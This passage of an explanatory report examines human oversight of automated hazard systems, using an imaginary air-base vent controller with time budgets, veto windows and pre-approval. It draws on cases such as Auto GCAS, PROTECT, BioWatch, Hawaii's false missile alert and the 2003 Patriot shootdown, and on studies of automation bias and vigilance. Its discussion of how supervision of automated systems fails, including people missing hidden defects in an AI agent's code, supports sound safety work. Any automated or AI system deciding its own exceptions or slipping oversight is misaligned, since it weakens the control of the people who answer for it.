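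Germany's air accident investigation bureau concluded in 2004 that the international rules and manuals on the airborne collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual gave most weight to the controller's instructions and treated the system as an additional aid. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization had already clarified that pilots should follow the system's command even when a controller contradicts it.

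Putting the machine first works because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate, assigning a climb to one and a descent to the other. The controller could not see these commands. Putting him first would not have solved the problem, because the cargo crew had no order from him that contradicted their machine and would still have descended.

The same reasoning sometimes favours a person over the machine. A duty officer at the air base may see a yellow-green cloud that has missed every detector, and so have information the software lacks. A sensible rule for Building 7 is that anyone's command to close the intakes overrides the software's decision to leave them open, and that once they are closed, only the duty officer's command can reopen them. Everyone in the building should know this before the first alarm, because people who disagree about who is in charge may each act reasonably and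 together cause a disaster.

### Departing from the rules and running out of them

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe their doctrine as authoritative but allow a US commander to depart from it when the commander judges that "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". Doctrine cannot cover every case. For example, a drill that puts everyone into full protective suits may be right on a cool day but dangerous for a unit doing heavy work in the desert, where heat could injure more people than a doubtful chemical threat would.

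Too much freedom to depart from rules is risky, because people under stress can mistake an inconvenient rule for an exceptional circumstance, and a departure that goes well once tends to become a habit. The Department of the Air Force limits departures by marking many of its requirements with a tier that shows who has the authority to waive them. The same idea would work for hazard software. The duty officer might be allowed to extend a closure, while only the base commander could suspend the rule. The system would record who made the exception, why, and when it ends.

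The planner should not have a commander's freedom to depart from a rule in exceptional circumstances. A commander can explain the decision and face the consequences. If the software could decide which circumstances were exceptional, its limits would apply only when it calculated that they should.

Some events fall outside every rule, so NEI 99-01, the nuclear industry's guide to writing emergency action levels, includes levels that the person in charge can declare on judgement when no listed threshold applies. Hazard software can't use judgement in that way, but it can identify when none of its rules fits, for example because a detector reports an unknown substance, a rule has expired or two rules conflict.

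When no rule applies, the software should keep any protection already in place and start no new physical action except a fallback that the commander has already approved. It should send the duty officer a short message with the readings, the actions so far, the reason no rule applies and the deadline for a decision. The handover is complete only when the officer accepts it. Until then, the software keeps calling the people on a list in order, because nobody is in charge if the message is on an unattended screen.

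The approved fallback can be very simple. The Canadian Coast Guard's *Contamination Prediction System for Merchant Ships at Sea and the MERWARN System* describes NATO's warning system for merchant ships, which assumes that every ship within 200 nautical miles of a coast may be in danger from fallout when a nuclear release begins on shore. Naval authorities then broadcast warnings in five standard types of message, and a captain can change course to avoid the danger zones.

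## Overseeing actions that cannot wait for a person

The rule for Building 7 lets software close the air intakes on the base commander's standing approval. A designer can judge whether that standing approval is necessary by calculating, in seconds, how long gas takes to reach the building and how long a person takes to decide.

### A time budget for Building 7

The building and the numbers in this example are imaginary. Chlorine reaches a fence-line detector 400 metres upwind of the intakes. In a wind of 4 metres per second, the gas reaches the intakes 100 seconds later. The detector takes 10 seconds to respond, the software takes 5 to combine that reading with the weather and the other detectors' readings, and the dampers take 30 to close. The automatic response therefore takes 45 seconds and finishes 55 seconds before the gas arrives.

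If the duty officer has to approve the closure, the officer must notice the alarm, check a camera and decide, which adds 75 seconds. The whole sequence then takes 120 seconds, and the dampers finish closing 20 seconds after the gas arrives. At this wind speed, the officer can approve the closure in time only if the detector is at least 480 metres away.

A time budget like this also shows which improvements are worth buying. Dampers that close in 10 seconds instead of 30 would make up the missing 20 seconds, as would moving the detector 80 metres farther out. A more thorough detector could lengthen the delay. Domestic Preparedness, in advice on choosing detectors for subways, notes that instruments with two or more detection processes in series usually respond more slowly than those with one. If the extra process took 20 seconds, approval would come 40 seconds late.

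The 75-second figure should come from timing officers on real shifts, including slow officers. If 75 seconds is only the median, approval will come too late half the time even at 480 metres. If officers decide within 150 seconds 95% of the time, the base can count on timely approval only beyond 780 metres.

### A rule that changes with distance and wind

Let d be the distance from the detector to the intakes in metres and u the wind speed in metres per second, so that the gas takes d ÷ u seconds to arrive. The software can then choose its mode:

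- Under 45 seconds, it closes the intakes at once. Some gas will get in, but a late closure still keeps out the rest of the cloud.
- From 45 to 120 seconds, it closes them without asking and tells the duty officer.
- Above 120 seconds, it asks the duty officer first.

| Wind speed | Automatic closure is in time beyond | Approval is possible beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 90 m | 240 m |
| 4 m/s | 180 m | 480 m |
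| 8 m/s | 360 m | 960 m |

With a detector at 400 metres, the software would request a person's approval before acting in a wind of 2 metres per second, but would act without it at 4 or 8 metres per second. At 8, it would have only 5 seconds to spare.

The formula fails in still air because it implies that the gas never arrives. Chlorine spreads under its own weight even in a calm, so the software might treat any wind below 2 metres per second as 2. Gusts can carry the front of a cloud faster than the average wind, which is a reason to use the strongest gust of the past ten minutes. If the wind hovers around a threshold, the mode could change several times an hour, so the software should fix the mode when an alarm starts. It should also show the current mode on the duty officer's screen at all times, because an officer who thinks the vents will close by themselves may not hurry to answer.

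Someone also has to decide what the software should do if the officer doesn't answer. In a wind of 2 metres per second, the dampers must start moving within 170 seconds of the gas reaching the detector. If the officer hasn't answered by then, the software should close the intakes, because a needless closure does little harm. If the decision is whether to evacuate, the software should hold the order and ask the next officer.

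Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure systems to switch between modes of oversight. Drawing on recent international standards, they accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time. Testers can check the last condition by timing the takeover against a time budget.

### What fits into 55 seconds

A veto window is the time between the system announcing an action and carrying it out. At Building 7, the software can announce the closure after 15 seconds and the dampers must start moving by 70 seconds, so the window can last at most 55 seconds, which is shorter than the 75 seconds the officer needs for a full check.

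That leaves the officer enough time to use what they already know, but not to find out anything new. They may know that a contractor is testing the detector or that a drill is under way, or they may see a lorry idling beside the fence. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, Leins suspects that a person watching an active system will almost never be able to pause, reflect, question it and stop it. Leins compares this person with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. William King, NDIA's speaker, says a human is "on the loop" when software acts before a person rules on the alarm, but that is true only if the person can still stop the software.

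Keeping the dampers open for the whole window is also risky. If the wind picks up to 5 metres per second, the gas arrives after 80 seconds, but the dampers don't finish closing until 100 seconds. It is safer to start closing them immediately and let the officer reverse the movement.

A veto button can also be too easy to press. Fewer than 1 in 100 single alarms at the base are real, so an officer who vetoed every closure would be right more than 99% of the time but would also block the closure when an alarm was real. One precaution is to make the officer choose a reason for the veto, such as a detector test or visible exhaust. The software can then reject the veto if a second detector of a different type also detects gas.

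Veto windows work better when the hazard is slow and the action is hard to undo. If a robot is about to spray decontaminant over a parked truck, a ten-minute window gives a mechanic time to remove the radio, and the contamination will still be there to treat afterwards.

### Approval in advance, renewal and review

Pre-authorisation removes the 75 seconds from the emergency. The commander approves a defined action under defined conditions beforehand, and can spend an afternoon discussing it with an engineer and a doctor. The weakness is that the commander decides without seeing the actual event.

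Starting with a reversible step limits the damage if the advance decision is wrong. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory reports on airborne threat mitigation for the NYC subway* (2025) calls responses "low-regret" if they have little operational consequence when the alarm is false. At Building 7, the dampers are shut 45 seconds after the gas reaches the detector, and the officer finishes checking the camera at 90 seconds. If the alarm was false, the rule still requires five minutes of clean readings before anyone reopens the intakes, so the occupants lose perhaps six or seven minutes of fresh air.

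If the alarm was real, closing the intakes gives people time for the harder decisions. At the leak rate in the earlier example (half the building's volume per hour), the indoor concentration after ten minutes in a steady cloud is about 8% of the outdoor concentration. The commander can use those ten minutes to find out whether the road is clear before deciding whether to evacuate.

Automatic expiry is useful for some approvals and actions but not others. The commander's approval should lapse after a set period, perhaps 30 days, and also when a new commander takes over, unless someone renews it, so that somebody has to review the rule. The closure itself should not lapse, as the rule for Building 7 already provides. A decontamination robot, however, should stop spraying after a few minutes unless a person renews the action, because stopping is usually harmless.

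An expired approval also removes protection. If the approval for Building 7 runs out at midnight, the software will need the duty officer's permission to act at one in the morning, and the officer's answer will come 20 seconds too late. The system should warn the commander's office several days before an approval expires, and the duty officer should have the power to extend it for one shift.

Prompt review matters because nobody approved this particular closure. Within an hour, the duty officer should establish whether there was gas at the detector and whether the approval should remain in force that night. By the next morning, the lorry will have gone and memories will have faded.

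### Advance control directives

The most developed proposal for approving fast actions beforehand is in *Meaningful Human Command*, by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023). Devitt asks how a commander can be morally and legally responsible for a machine that acts too fast, or too slowly, for human attention. The chapter is mainly about weapons, but its definition of an autonomous system includes unarmed ones, and one example is a robot that searches a collapsed tunnel for miners.

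Devitt proposes an **advance control directive**, in which a commander sets out what a machine may do during a period when nobody can intervene. Devitt models it on the advance care directive used in medicine, which records the treatments a patient wants or refuses if they later lose the ability to decide. Advance care directives emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatment near the end of life, such as tube feeding or resuscitation.

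Before the directive is signed, a team of commanders, lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators works through possible situations and settles the triggers, the permitted actions and their order. During the operation, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive and takes only the actions the directive allows. It keeps a record and delivers it when contact resumes, and the team uses this record to revise the next directive.

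Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain. The right-hand column applies the list to Building 7.

| Content | Possible entry for Building 7 |
|---|---|
| Description of the equipment | Dampers close in 30 seconds; detectors also respond to diesel exhaust |
| Conditions for its use | Normal occupancy; no building work near the intakes |
| Permitted missions and limits | Close the intakes and stop the fans for chlorine |
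| Governance and legal duties | The base emergency plan and the fire regulations |
| Commander's goals and risk preferences | Five needless closures a month are better than one late closure |
| Lines of responsibility | Maker: damper faults. Commander: thresholds. Duty officer: reopening |
| Safety procedures | A hand switch at every exit, with a weekly test |
| Damaged equipment | The on-call engineer frees a jammed damper |
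| Records | Readings, wind, model version, times and commands |

The fifth entry is most often missing from technical rules. An engineer who later wants to change a threshold of 1 ppm can't tell from the number how many false alarms the commander was willing to accept at that setting, and so has no basis for choosing a new one.

To prepare, commanders rehearse fast decisions in a simulation slowed to give them time to think because, according to Devitt, training can speed up practised reactions but not careful reasoning. (Simulations of slow operations, such as months of underwater surveillance, run faster than real time.) At one-twelfth of normal speed, the 100 seconds at Building 7 become 20 minutes. In the simulation, the detector takes 2 minutes to respond and the software another minute. The commander can then stop the clock, examine exactly the information the software has, and decide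 whether to close the intakes before seeing what the software does.

The team should repeat this with faults added. Devitt describes a research tool that adds errors to simulated sensors and delays or corrupts messages. When subordinates in the simulation receive bad data, they may carry out orders the commander never intended. For Building 7, the team could shift the wind direction by 20 degrees or park a lorry beside the detector. It should finish with a run at full speed, so that the commander sees how little a person could have done at the time.

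If the commander and the software disagree, someone has to change the rule or withhold approval. If they agree in all n test scenarios, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence, by a standard statistical approximation called the rule of three. After 60 scenarios without a disagreement, for example, the commander might still disagree with the software in 1 case in 20. This estimate assumes that the scenarios are independent and resemble real alarms.

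Devitt wants commanders to meet standards similar to those for a valid care directive. Commanders must be free from pressure, capable of the reasoning involved and properly informed, and a directive based on misleading information is invalid. In medicine, a record of repeated, detailed conversations with experts carries more weight than a single talk. An auditor could apply the same test by checking whether the commander spent hours on the simulation or only signed a form.

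Devitt offers this as a method to develop and reports no trial of it. In medicine, care directives have helped in some settings, but Devitt cites extensive evidence that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and the conversations rarely cover what later happens. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions and that the machine will keep to the agreement. This argument is more convincing for a damper than for a weapon moving through a city.

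### When nobody foresaw the case

A storm cuts the power to Building 7, and 200 people from a neighbouring barracks take shelter there. Someone runs a petrol generator in the entrance hall. Chlorine then reaches the fence, the software closes the intakes and stops the fans as the commander had approved, and carbon monoxide from the generator builds up indoors. The event meets the terms of the approval, but the commander would not have agreed to close the building with people and a running generator inside.

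The same problem arises in medicine. Someone who signs a form refusing a ventilator while imagining the last stage of dementia may arrive at hospital with a severe but treatable allergic reaction. The patient probably did not consent to dying of an allergy, and a doctor can interpret the form by its purpose, which a relative may know. The dampers respond only to the conditions in the approval, so the commander's purpose has to be written into those conditions before the event. For Building 7, the approval could lapse when occupancy exceeds a limit, or a carbon monoxide alarm could restart the fans and call the duty officer.

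Adding conditions to an approval helps only with cases that somebody has thought of. For other cases, it makes more sense to judge the approval by the worst the action could do. A closure that anyone in the building can notice and the duty officer can reverse within minutes will seldom be disastrous, even in bizarre circumstances, so a commander can reasonably accept responsibility in advance for closures in situations nobody foresaw. That would not be reasonable for an evacuation, which could send thousands of people towards a flooded bridge.

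The analogy is also weak because patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders decide about other people's. Devitt answers the objection that commanders take no physical risk by saying that they risk blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused a wrong. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't mean the occupants have consented. The base should at least tell the people who work in Building 7 that the vents can close by themselves and show them where the hand switch is.

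### Judgement that moves into the design

Annett and Giordano (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Losing the Loop*, a two-part article from the US National Defense University. They argue that as systems become more autonomous, human authority moves "upstream" into design, programming and authorisation. Designers, commanders and operators then share this authority, which makes it less clear who is accountable for the result. People also grow used to a fast and consistent system and question it less.

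In the second part, Annett and Giordano describe five levels of autonomy. A pre-authorised vent controller resembles the fourth, in which the system selects and carries out actions within a defined mission and people exercise their authority beforehand. On their account, people lose the chance to deliberate at the point of action, so they have less influence when it matters most. Annett and Giordano also value friction, the delays that used to make people pause and reflect.

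In Building 7, deliberation at the moment of action was never possible, because 120 seconds were needed and only 100 were available. Unless people deliberated beforehand, the vents would close too late. People may also make a better decision in an afternoon with engineers than in a minute alone with a siren sounding.

Annett and Giordano partly accept this. Their definition of meaningful human involvement includes the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override outputs "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". They propose compulsory human checkpoints when an action escalates, understandable outputs and auditable logs, but allow more autonomy, with safeguards, for urgent operations. Closing the intakes automatically and leaving the decision to evacuate to a person fits that proposal quite well.

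Some of the disagreement is about what the "loop" is. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the phrase is appealing as a simplified description of people's part in an automated process. Military Ethics UK's *Principles into Practice* notes that it can refer to anything from a strategic decision to a real-time task. The commander of Building 7, for example, has no part in the 100-second loop that closes the dampers but does take part in the 30-day loop that renews the approval.

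Two parts of the objection still hold. Someone on the spot may know about the generator, which earlier planning could not have revealed, so people in the building need a quick way to report it. Annett and Giordano also warn that judging a system's results by the data that prompted its action can confirm the system's own assumptions. If the software reports that a closure "prevented 40 exposures", it may have calculated that number from the same forecast that triggered the closure. A separate air sampler at the intake would show whether any gas arrived.

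The articles are less reliable on the law. They cite Directive 3000.09 as requiring human involvement in all operational use of AI-based systems, but the directive applies only to weapon systems.

### Cameras and chemical alarms in the subway

In March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Sandia National Laboratories' *PROTECT* notes that the attack affected several stations in less than ten minutes because the trains carried the nerve agent with them. According to DomPrep's *Revisiting PROTECT*, authorities needed more than 75 minutes to gather information and coordinate a response.

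In the American system PROTECT (Program for Response Options and Technology Enhancements for Chemical/Biological Terrorism), cameras turn automatically towards a chemical detector when it sounds, so that staff can see whether people are collapsing. The software estimates which stations and trains are contaminated and whether gas will reach the street. According to Argonne National Laboratory, which led the program, the operator then sees a list of recommended steps, such as stopping trains, opening or closing ventilation shafts, or ordering an evacuation. The operator decides what to do.

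The developers tested the system in the Washington Metro in December 2001. Argonne National Laboratory's *Subway emergency response time slashed* (2003) reports that response time fell from 35 minutes to 5. Sources agree more closely on the new time than on the earlier one, which DomPrep gives as "an estimated 31 minutes" and another Argonne page gives as over an hour.

The exercise did not test detection. Sandia LabNews describes an actor spilling water in a station closed for the night, a computer model of the plume and simulated detector responses. The exercise showed that staff, who presumably knew it was coming, could coordinate quickly once they had good information. PROTECT went into permanent service in March 2003 and had spread to more than a dozen Washington stations by 2005. A DomPrep article by the marketing director of the company that licenses the software says PROTECT covers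 more than 200 million passengers a year. Those figures show that transit agencies were willing to use it, but not how often it gives a false alarm.

PROTECT is a good model for reducing the officer's 75 seconds, because a camera that has already turned saves the officer from searching for the right one. But 5 minutes is three times as long as the gas takes to reach Building 7. In a subway, acting within 5 minutes is still very useful, because the operator can stop trains that would otherwise carry the agent to more stations.

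Camera footage is also better evidence for a release than against one. Passengers collapsing beside a detector strongly suggest an attack, but passengers walking normally don't rule out a biological agent that causes no symptoms for days. At the base, the camera may show only an empty fence even during a chlorine release, because low concentrations are hard to see and nobody is there to fall ill. An officer should not veto a closure merely because the picture looks normal.

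New York is now looking at measures that need less confirmation than an evacuation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory released a harmless aerosol at Grand Central Station, with DNA barcodes to distinguish batches, and used it to compare combinations of air curtains, filters and a fine water spray that brings particles down. Trina Vian, who led the project, warns that mass evacuations can injure people and that false alarms reduce trust in the authorities. Switching on a filter after a doubtful alarm is therefore an easier decision than evacuating the station. The transit authority will use the laboratory's report to extend PROTECT to neighbouring stations, and expected to finish the extension in 2026.

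### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters takes control from the pilot for a few seconds when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and gives control back. According to Aviation Today (2018), it acts only once the aircraft has passed the point where a pilot could react. Most of the pilots it is meant to save are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high g-forces, so asking for their approval would be pointless.

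*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and if it kept interrupting them they would soon do so and lose its protection. Earlier systems that only gave warnings failed partly because of false alarms and partly because the pilot still had to respond correctly.

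To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The engineers defined the **nuisance budget** as the time between the moment when a pull-up stops being annoying and the last moment when it still works. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move towards each other as the system gets close to acting. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Experimental test pilots know such equipment unusually well, so pilots in ordinary squadrons might have reacted differently.

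Automatic ground collision avoidance has the best results of any precedent here. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, but a fighter that was diving at the ground and then climbed away is fairly convincing evidence of a save. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the system as still in service on F-16s and being expanded.

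A vent controller could adopt the nuisance budget, which is the time between when people would stop objecting to an automatic action and when that action must start. People in Building 7 hardly mind a vent closure, so their budget runs from 15 seconds, when the software can first act, to 70 seconds, when the dampers must start to move. People would object to an evacuation until the evidence was nearly conclusive, and by then it might be too late.

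The comparison fails on prediction because a gas cloud is harder to forecast than a collision with the ground. A fighter's computer has a terrain map and the aircraft's speed and position, and the terrain doesn't move. Gas forecasts are often wrong by a factor of two and sometimes put the cloud in the wrong street. The safe response to doubt also differs. According to the FAA VAIL project, Auto GCAS doesn't intervene if it can't verify its orientation data, because the pilot is usually still flying. If Building 7 loses its detectors during an attack, doing nothing leaves the intakes open, and nobody may be watching them.

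A system that works well can also tempt people to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them. Similarly, a base could store chlorine closer to the offices once the vents close automatically.

### Thirty minutes without relying on operators

Nuclear engineers have dealt with slow human responses by leaving operator action out of the early part of the safety case. German standards require a plant's automatic systems to control the accidents it was designed for without relying on manual action in the first 30 minutes, though operators may still act during that time. British regulators have long used a similar figure.

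This suits Building 7 well. Designers could assume that nobody will respond for the first two minutes, show that the occupants are safe anyway, and treat a faster response as a bonus. They would then have no reason to assume unrealistically alert officers to meet the time budget.

The assumption doesn't protect a plant from operators who intervene wrongly. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. A few minutes later, operators reduced the flow because they believed the reactor system held too much water, and about half the core melted. Building 7 has the same weakness if an officer can reopen the intakes on a hunch, so the rule requires five minutes of clean readings first.

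Reactor designers also have more control over how much time there is to respond. They can gain 30 minutes by adding water tanks and spare pumps, but an air base can't slow the wind. The nearest equivalent is to make buildings more airtight, so that people inside stay safe for longer even if the dampers close late. Stopping a reactor's chain reaction is also nearly always the right first step, while an air intake has no position that is always safe.

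### Hawaii's 38 minutes

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile, with instructions to take shelter immediately. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had started an unannounced drill, and an officer who believed the attack was real sent the live alert. The software asked the officer to confirm, but a confirmation prompt does not prevent a false alert when the person sending it believes the threat is real.

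According to the agency's timeline, officials confirmed with US Pacific Command within about three minutes that there had been no launch. A few minutes later they cancelled the alert, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The governor had known since 8:09 that the alert was false, but he did not repeat the correction until 8:24 and later said that he had forgotten his Twitter password. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

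Staff spent most of that time working out how to retract the warning. The Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that the state agency had no prepared message for a false alert. Staff had to decide which type of alert to use, consult the federal emergency agency and write the text, while families hid in bathrooms and storm drains. Afterwards, the state required two people to send an alert and added a cancellation message that staff could send within seconds.

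A person sent Hawaii's false alert, but a machine could send one faster and to just as many people. Every automatic warning at the air base should therefore have a prewritten, tested cancellation that goes to the same phones, loudspeakers and screens. The duty officer and a deputy should both be able to send the cancellation without looking for a password, and drills should time it as they time the warning.

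The officer still needs to be careful about cancelling the alarm, because telling people to come outside while gas remains could be worse than a false alarm. If the officer isn't yet sure, they can send a second prepared message saying that the base is checking the alarm and that people should stay indoors until they hear more. Once the officer has evidence that there was no gas, sending the correction should take seconds.

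## Keeping operators able to notice errors and step in

To oversee the software, the duty officer responsible for Building 7 has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a better action, and still have time to act. The officer has a screen, a camera and a button that reverses the dampers. This would qualify as human oversight under many specifications, even if the officer never looked at the screen. The button lets the officer act, but it doesn't help them notice or understand the problem.

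People who supervise machines can lose the ability to notice errors and step in for several reasons. **Automation bias** is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, which can lead someone to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. Operators who only watch while a machine does the work can lose **situation awareness**, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People also get worse at spotting a rare signal the longer they watch for it, which is called the **vigilance decrement**.

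### Experiments on supervising machines

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a duty officer's task. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the cadets then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 young people with some university education had done the same task in 2022.

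In the easier rounds, participants could check each aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, but they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the two surveys were three years apart.

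The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems implausible, because only about half of the trials included correct advice, so people would have had to reject it nine times out of ten. The figure probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those whose first answer was correct.

Experts make this mistake too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They assessed half of the images under time pressure. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after seeing a faulty prediction. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting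 errors larger. For a hazard forecast, the size of the error could matter more than the number of errors.

People are also poor judges of their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect. Similarly, a duty officer who confirms that every light on the panel is green may be relying on a check that could not reveal the fault.

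Wang, Xing and colleagues measured situation awareness more directly in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026). Eighteen people monitored a simulated ground vehicle or drone while up to three others converged on it. They reported lower awareness and a higher workload with the drone, which faced threats from above and below as well as from the sides. A vest that vibrated on the side of the threat improved their awareness without adding to their workload. But participants rated their own awareness, and such ratings tend to reflect confidence more than knowledge. The trials were also too short to show what happens after hours of monitoring.

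Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) is the classic study of long watches. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on language models, summarises later research as showing that detection gets worse as signals become rarer and the watch longer. Operators watching for a gas release may face a signal that comes only once in decades.

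An alarm alerts the officer to gas, so vigilance matters most for faults that trigger no alarm. For example, a detector stuck at zero gives the same reading as a working detector in clean air. Software should check for such faults, because nobody can be expected to monitor zero readings all night and notice that one is wrong.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, and four that did not. The effect was weaker or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work. Many of the other studies used online workers who had little reason to check the machine's output.

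### Chemical alarms in the Gulf War

US forces used 12,000 M8A1 automatic chemical alarms in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *New DOD report explains M8A1 chemical alarms used in Gulf War* (1997). Even if each device had sounded falsely only once a month, there would have been about 400 false alarms a day across the force.

According to GulfLINK, making the M8A1 alarm more sensitive to nerve agents also made it more likely to respond to harmless substances. Vehicle exhaust and burning fuel could set it off, and heat and blowing sand often caused problems in the Gulf.

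Commanders learned to discount the M8A1 alarm. The commander of one cavalry squadron told U.S. Department of Defense investigators that his chemical officer occasionally mentioned a false M8A1 alarm during the air war. Nobody notified him of a positive result from any other equipment, so he never ordered his units into a higher level of protection. That decision was reasonable if someone had properly checked each alarm, but dangerous if people routinely assumed the alarms were false.

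Checking was difficult because the other equipment could also be wrong. Jon Palfreman, a PBS producer, describes detector paper that changed colour on contact with bug spray, and a more reliable chemical test kit that pesticides and smoke could still affect. DVIDS's *Suspected Chemical Incidents 'Unlikely,' Reports Conclude* describes a case involving the Fox, an armoured vehicle with a mass spectrometer, whose crew detected traces of three chemical agents within 100 metres of each other at an ammunition site. A bomb disposal team found nothing the next day, and investigators later attributed the readings to battlefield contaminants, a nearby orchard or a factory.

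Not every Gulf War alarm can be dismissed as false, however. PBS's *Detections of Chemical Weapons* lists a Czech team's report of sarin on 19 January 1991, based on wet chemistry and a mobile laboratory. Several methods that agree are much better evidence than one alarm. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *11th Marines* (1998), investigators likewise did not accept an alarm alone as certain evidence of a chemical agent.

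### BioWatch and its 149 detections

BioWatch, a US programme that began in 2003, collects air samples in major cities and tests them for dangerous microbes. It produced 149 mistaken detections from 2003 through 2014, about one a month, according to a figure from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Most were for the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever, and were apparently triggered by its harmless relatives.

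None of the system's 149 detections came from an attack, so for a mayor deciding whether to close an airport, all of them were false positives. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security objected to that term because the test had correctly detected genetic material in the air.

Public health authorities disregarded each alert, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. Their hesitation makes sense because, by the rule of three, 149 alerts without an attack are still compatible with a 2% chance that the next one is real. Homeland Security designed BioWatch to detect attacks that would cause at least 10,000 casualties, and a 2% chance of 10,000 casualties amounts to 200 expected casualties. Acting on a false alarm could also do harm, and HSToday, a trade publication, mentions closing airports and shopping centres and giving medicine to people who had not been infected.

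The officials knew about the false alarms, but GAO found no reliable evidence of what BioWatch could detect, so nobody could say how many attacks it would miss. Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, said authorities needed assurance that the system was "not crying wolf", as MPR News' *U.S. bioterrorism detection program is unreliable, report finds* (2015) reports. False alarms are tiring, but an unknown miss rate is worse, because the absence of an alarm is then only weak evidence that no attack has occurred.

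### Ignoring every alarm and approving every action

Some people respond to frequent false alarms by ignoring them, while others approve whatever the machine proposes. Both do so because they have learned from experience that looking at the evidence hardly ever changes the outcome.

The air base in the earlier examples should expect 100 false alarms from one detector for every real release. With 20 detectors, that becomes about 2,000 false alarms, spread over roughly 27 years. Most duty officers would therefore finish their careers without seeing a real release, and without seeing any evidence that checking the camera made a difference.

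The habit they develop probably depends on how burdensome the response is. Officers will tend to approve every vent closure because doing so takes little effort, while soldiers who would have to wear a miserable protective suit in the desert will tend to dismiss the alarm.

An organisation can measure either habit by staging alarms, half for real releases and half false. It then takes the share of real alarms the officer acts on and subtracts the share of false alarms the officer acts on.

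| Officer's habit | Acts on real alarms | Acts on false alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Checks the camera and the other detectors | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

An officer who scores zero adds nothing to the software. Telling that officer to pay more attention is unlikely to help for long. Asking for a decision only when the evidence is good enough to make one worthwhile would be more useful. After one alarm, for example, the software could close the vents and log the alarm. It could call the officer about a possible evacuation only after a second, independent detector had sounded, when the chance of a real release is about 47%. The officer would then need more drills, because fewer calls mean less practice.

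### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery received no friendly identification signal from the jet, and the battery's operators believed they were under attack.

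Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Patriot crew had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats and did not teach them to identify false alarms. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked information that might have contradicted what the screen showed.

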